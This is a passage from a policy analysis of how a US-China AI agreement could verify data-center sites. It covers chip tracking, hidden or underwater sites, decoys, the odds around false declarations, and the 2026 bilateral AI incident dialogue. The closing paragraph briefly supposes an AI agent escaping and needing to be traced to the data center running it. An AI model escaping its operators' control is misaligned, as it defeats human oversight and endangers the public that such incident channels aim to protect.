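Accounting for chips is a check that doesn't require finding the building. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million untraced. Those are unlikely to be in one place, but a million H100s together would make a site about two-thirds as powerful as Colossus 2.

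New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to a declared site, the parties would need to search for hidden clusters only once, when the agreement began. The tracking would have to include chips that China makes for itself. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

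Some hiding places would be especially hard to search. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater data center could support a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, though only under demanding conditions. Its heat would probably be detectable only in very shallow or calm water. Acoustic sensors might help if the agreement allowed inspectors to use them, and repair work might reveal the site. A data center in a mine would be easier to maintain, and its builders could disguise the excavation as mining. No single method reliably finds such sites, so the paper recommends combining several.

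Six of the eight proposals include inspections of suspect sites, the usual remedy for incomplete lists. Five protect whistleblowers, who may be more useful than satellites when builders are careful to hide a site. An agreement could also allow unarmed observation flights. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries used such flights to show that they weren't hiding missile deployments. Aircraft can photograph a site from closer than satellites can, but they too show only the outside of a building.

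An owner could also list sites that hold no important chips, to draw strikes away from the real ones. A convincing decoy would need a substation, working fans and a source of heat. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 200 megawatts of electric heaters for a year would cost about $105 million, while a real site of that size would cost about $7.6 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. Inspectors could expose such a decoy by walking through it. The host could cover the labels on a rack but would still have to show that it held chips. A working data center that only serves customers would be a better decoy, because inspectors would have to find out what its chips were doing.

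### False labels and outdated declarations

Unreliable labels can still help an attacker. Suppose the owner of eight sites names one as decisive, and a rival strikes it along with two of the others chosen at random. If there is an 80 percent chance that the label is true, and every weapon works, the rival has an 86 percent chance of hitting the decisive site. If there is only a 50 percent chance that the label is true, the rival's chance is 64 percent, compared with 37.5 percent from striking three sites at random. The label lowers the rival's chance only if it is less reliable than a random guess, which would be right one time in eight. That could happen if the owner chose the label to mislead.

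Random visits make lying riskier. If inspectors visit two of the seven supposedly harmless sites each quarter and always recognize a false label, one false label has a 71 percent chance of going undetected for the first quarter and a 26 percent chance of going undetected for a year, so a short training run would probably escape detection. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a more permanent check, in which chips can't switch from serving a model to training one without authorization and connect only to an approved list of other chips. This would make it harder to convert a customer site secretly, but it wouldn't stop the owner from using that site for automated research, which can run in serving mode.

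Honest declarations go out of date as well. The IT power of Colossus 2 grew by about 32 percent between September and the end of November 2026. The record capacity for a single data center doubles every ten months. If a site grew that fast, a yearly declaration would understate its capacity by a factor of 2.3 just before the next one was due. With quarterly declarations, the error would stay below a factor of 1.25, which is within the usual error of estimates from satellite images. The owner of a new site could notify its rival when it began clearing the land, many months before any chips arrived.

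If an owner declared a single site decisive, it would tell a thief where to go next each time it updated the declaration. Declaring a group of three sites would let the owner move the project among them without announcing the move.

### Third parties and private owners

A rival could pass the list to an ally or lose it to hackers. This would matter little for large American sites, since so much about them is already public, but China would be revealing more. The agreement could forbid sharing. An owner could also vary harmless details in each copy, such as the exact boundary of a site, so that it could tell whether a leaked list came from the rival, the inspectorate or its own officials. Although this couldn't undo a leak, it might discourage one.

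A treaty would bind governments, but companies own most of the sites, so the usual solution is a national law that requires companies to report to their government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would need such rules before they could warn each other about AI incidents. If the agreement required declaring what each site is used for, the law would have to cover tenants as well as owners, because a cloud provider may not know what its customers are running. Koopmanschap and Barten find that only two of the eight proposals require compute providers to identify their customers.

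It is also unclear which government should declare a foreign site. At Stargate UAE, for example, an Emirati company is building on Emirati land for American partners. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the advanced chips they can use this way, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An agreement could assign the duty to the state whose company runs the project, but that state would still need the host country's consent to admit inspectors. The problem would shrink if President Trump stopped American companies from building data centers abroad, as he announced he would, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

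### The US-China dialogue

As far as public reports show, the AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 has not covered site transparency. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry described both talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported that the two governments had not specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share.

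The agenda was not much broader in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let each side warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and keeping humans in command of them. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports the same agenda.

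Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Besides the understanding on human involvement in military decisions, Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ did not report what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. It isn't clear whether the dialogue's round of talks, due by November, took place separately. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

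Experts who spoke to VOA expected a system for reporting incidents rather than comprehensive governance. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought it would focus on incidents that do serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally disabling a hospital's computers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a panel discussion that the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government in that position will probably be reluctant to give its rival a list showing how much computing power it has.

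The incident channel could still help prepare for such a list. Triolo said the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions, and that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The same staff could later handle confidential declarations of sites. They may need to protect information about sites even sooner, because a useful warning about an escaped AI agent might have to identify the company that built it and the data center that was running it.
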